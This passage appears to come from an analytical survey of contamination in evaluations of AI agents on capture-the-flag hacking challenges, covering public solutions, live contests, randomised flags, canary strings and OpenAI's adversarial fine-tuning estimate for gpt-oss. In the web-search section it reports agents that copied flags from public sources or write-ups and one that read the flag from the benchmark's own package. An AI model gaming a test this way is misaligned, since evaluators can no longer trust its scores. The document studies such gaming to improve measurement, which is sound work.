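| o3-mini | 23 (27%) | 23 (35%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 (20%) | 19 (29%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 (11%) | 9 (14%) |
| All 17 models together | 390 of 1,445 (27%) | 464 of 1,105 (42%) |

Every model did worse on the challenges with public solutions. (The paper gives 10.59% for both of DeepSeek-V3's scores, but nine out of 65 is 13.8%.) Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has not meaningfully inflated the scores.

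The comparison supports a weaker conclusion. A public solution can't make a challenge harder, so the two groups must differ in some other way, most likely in difficulty. A difference in difficulty can hide the effect of leaked solutions. If the models would have solved only 20% of the 85 challenges without remembering solutions, then leaks added seven percentage points, and the results would be the same. Some solutions to the second group may also be public, because players post their own write-ups when the organisers publish nothing.

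Wang and colleagues collected the success rates of the top ten human competitors on 100 of the challenges, and the benchmark includes this data. A better comparison would use challenges that the humans found equally hard, which would remove much of the difference in difficulty.

A team that fine-tunes a small model could report the gain separately for challenges with and without public write-ups. A before-and-after study has an advantage because each group contains the same challenges in both measurements. If the score rises sharply on the challenges with write-ups and barely moves on the rest, the training data probably contained the answers. None of the 17 models in AICrypto was small, and none had a fine-tuned counterpart, so nobody has yet made this comparison on these challenges.

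### Live contests

Challenges from a contest that is still running have no public solutions. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) presents a system that enters language-model agents in live contests. If every agent had its own account, the extra teams would distort the scoreboard. If they shared one, a challenge solved by one agent would appear as solved to all the others. The system therefore uses a program between the agents and the contest server that keeps a separate record for each agent and passes on only the first correct flag for each challenge.

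GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in two harnesses, attempted live challenges from five contests in 2025. The percentages imply that there were 176 of these challenges. For comparison, the same agents attempted 180 older challenges from NYU CTF Bench. Each agent had three attempts per challenge and about $3 per attempt. The average success rate was 6.3% on the live challenges and 14.4% on the older ones.

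All three models scored between 2.2 and 2.4 times as high on the old challenges as on the new ones. Lee and colleagues name contamination and a difference in difficulty as possible causes, and write that they can't separate them. A public rating of contests puts the two sets at roughly the same level, but it rates whole events, not single challenges. A difference in difficulty would produce such a steady ratio, whereas contamination would do so only if three companies' models had absorbed about the same amount of material about the old challenges.

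To test for contamination more directly, the researchers told two of the models to rely on their own reasoning and not use any prior knowledge of the challenge. The number of solved challenges on the old set fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The researchers took this as a sign that much of the original success came from recalled solutions. But a model can't reliably distinguish a remembered solution from general knowledge of the subject, so the instruction may have suppressed both.

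Solutions can also leak during the test. When Lee and colleagues gave one of the harnesses a web search, its success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.6% (68 of 540) to 24.1% (130 of 540). The logs contained 71 cases of cheating, 63 in which the agent copied the flag from a public source and eight in which it followed a write-up. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it. Copying could therefore account for the whole rise. The survey by He and colleagues lists the 71 cases as memorisation, but the agents looked the answers up. An evaluator can prevent that by cutting off internet access, but can't remove a memorised solution from a finished model by changing the harness.

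Live contest challenges are too hard for small models. Untuned Qwen3 8B solved 1.6% of NYU CTF Bench. If its success rate fell by the same ratio as those of the larger models, it would solve about one of the 176 live challenges, and the version with Cyber-Zero training would solve about five. Luck could easily produce that difference, so a useful comparison would need many more contests, or easier ones for beginners.

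Small open models don't have to be tested while a contest is running. A released model's parameters don't change, so its original training data can't include a contest held after its release, even if a team tests the model a year later. The team only has to save the challenges, block internet access and keep later write-ups out of its own training data.

### Release dates

This is a version of a common precaution, testing only on material published after the model's training cut-off (the date of its newest training data). Happe and Cito report that several studies of AI hacking choose their vulnerabilities this way, and they raise two objections.

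Information about a vulnerability can appear before its publication date. Attackers sometimes use a flaw before defenders announce it, and research or attack code may already be circulating. This matters less for capture-the-flag contests, because organisers keep their challenges secret until the start, but a new challenge can still reuse an old idea with a well-known solution.

The second objection is that a cut-off excludes older techniques. Company networks often run old protocols and services, and a test without them would miss much of what a penetration tester finds in practice. A small model's score on new flaws alone could misrepresent its value to a security team. Evaluators could report separate scores for old and new material, so that a leak in the old part doesn't affect the new score.

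A fine-tuned model also has two cut-off dates, and the later one determines which challenges are new to it. A challenge from 2024 may be new to a model whose original training ended in 2023, but not to the same model after fine-tuning on write-ups from 2025. By this standard, none of the three benchmarks in the Cyber-Zero study is new to the fine-tuned models.

### Randomised names and flags

Happe and Cito advise randomising a test's details, which lets the test keep older material. If the flag also changes with every run, a memorised flag fails and reveals that the model relied on memory. Whole practice machines were generated on the same principle for the Linux test.

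A model trained on a challenge's public solution can still follow the same steps to a new flag, even if evaluators randomise the details. Some contest challenges have the flag built into a file, so changing the flag would mean rebuilding the challenge.

Differences in scores between the original and randomised versions can also mislead. When Zhuo and colleagues randomised ports, paths, flags and other settings in the CTF-Dojo containers, the number of challenges solved at least once in four attempts rose from 169 to 211 for Qwen3-Coder and from 156 to 217 for DeepSeek-V3. If the models had relied on remembered details, the numbers should have fallen. The researchers attribute the rise partly to faulty containers, since some fixed set-ups were broken in every attempt, and new settings gave the model another chance at a working one. Evaluators who want to measure memory this way first need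 to check that both versions can be solved.

### Marker strings and planted questions

A marker string, or canary, is a unique random text that a test's developers put in its files and documentation. If a model can complete the string, its training data contained those files. The string can't reveal training on a player's write-up on another website, because the write-up doesn't include it. A small model may also have been trained on the files without memorising the string, so a model that can't complete it may still have been trained on the solutions.

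A team can also plant some test questions in its own training data. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two 8B models that had the same training, except that one also received questions from five general benchmarks, repeated between 1 and 256 times. The paper tests several methods of detecting which questions the model had seen. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the methods scored between 0.52 and 0.56 for questions that appeared once, and above 0.96 for questions repeated at least 64 times. Such methods would therefore probably miss a write-up that appears only once in the training data.

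The planted questions show how the detector's output relates to real exposure, and about ten of them were enough for this. The researchers can then correct each answer by its probability of being a memory. Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, c the estimated probability that the model saw the question in training, and q the estimated probability that it would have answered correctly anyway. The corrected result for the question is

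cq + (1 − c)y

A correct answer with c = 0.8 and q = 0.1 counts as 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28 instead of 1. The corrected score is the average over all questions.

Wei, Li and colleagues show that dropping every question a model has probably seen gives a misleading score when those questions are harder or easier than the rest. The 17 models tested on AICrypto solved 33% of its 150 challenges. Dropping the 85 that have official solutions would raise their score to 42%, even though this is meant to remove an unfair advantage.

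The method needs access to the training data, so a security team could use it for its own fine-tuning but not for the model's original training. Wei, Li and colleagues tested it on short questions, and nobody has tried it on challenges that take dozens of commands, where q would be much harder to estimate.

All these checks work on whole tests or groups of challenges. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* points out that contamination detectors can't be used to assess a single success, but the record of an agent's commands can. If an agent submits the correct flag without opening the file that contains it, the success doesn't count as evidence of skill. When a small model has only a handful of successes, a person can read all the records in an afternoon.

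### The same design for estimating misuse

In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model too large for one ordinary graphics card, OpenAI used a before-and-after comparison to estimate how dangerous the model could become if someone fine-tuned it for attacks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a deliberately fine-tuned version on contest challenges and simulated networks. The fine-tuned version still performed below OpenAI's o3 model, which the company had already rated below its "High" level of cybersecurity risk. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach that level either.

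If test solutions leak into the fine-tuning data, the developer overestimates the danger and may hold back a harmless model. Wallace and colleagues dropped the Cybench challenges that overlapped with their other contest sets. A leak into the original training data would not hide a danger, because memorised solutions can only raise the final score, and a safety decision depends more on that score than on the gain from fine-tuning.
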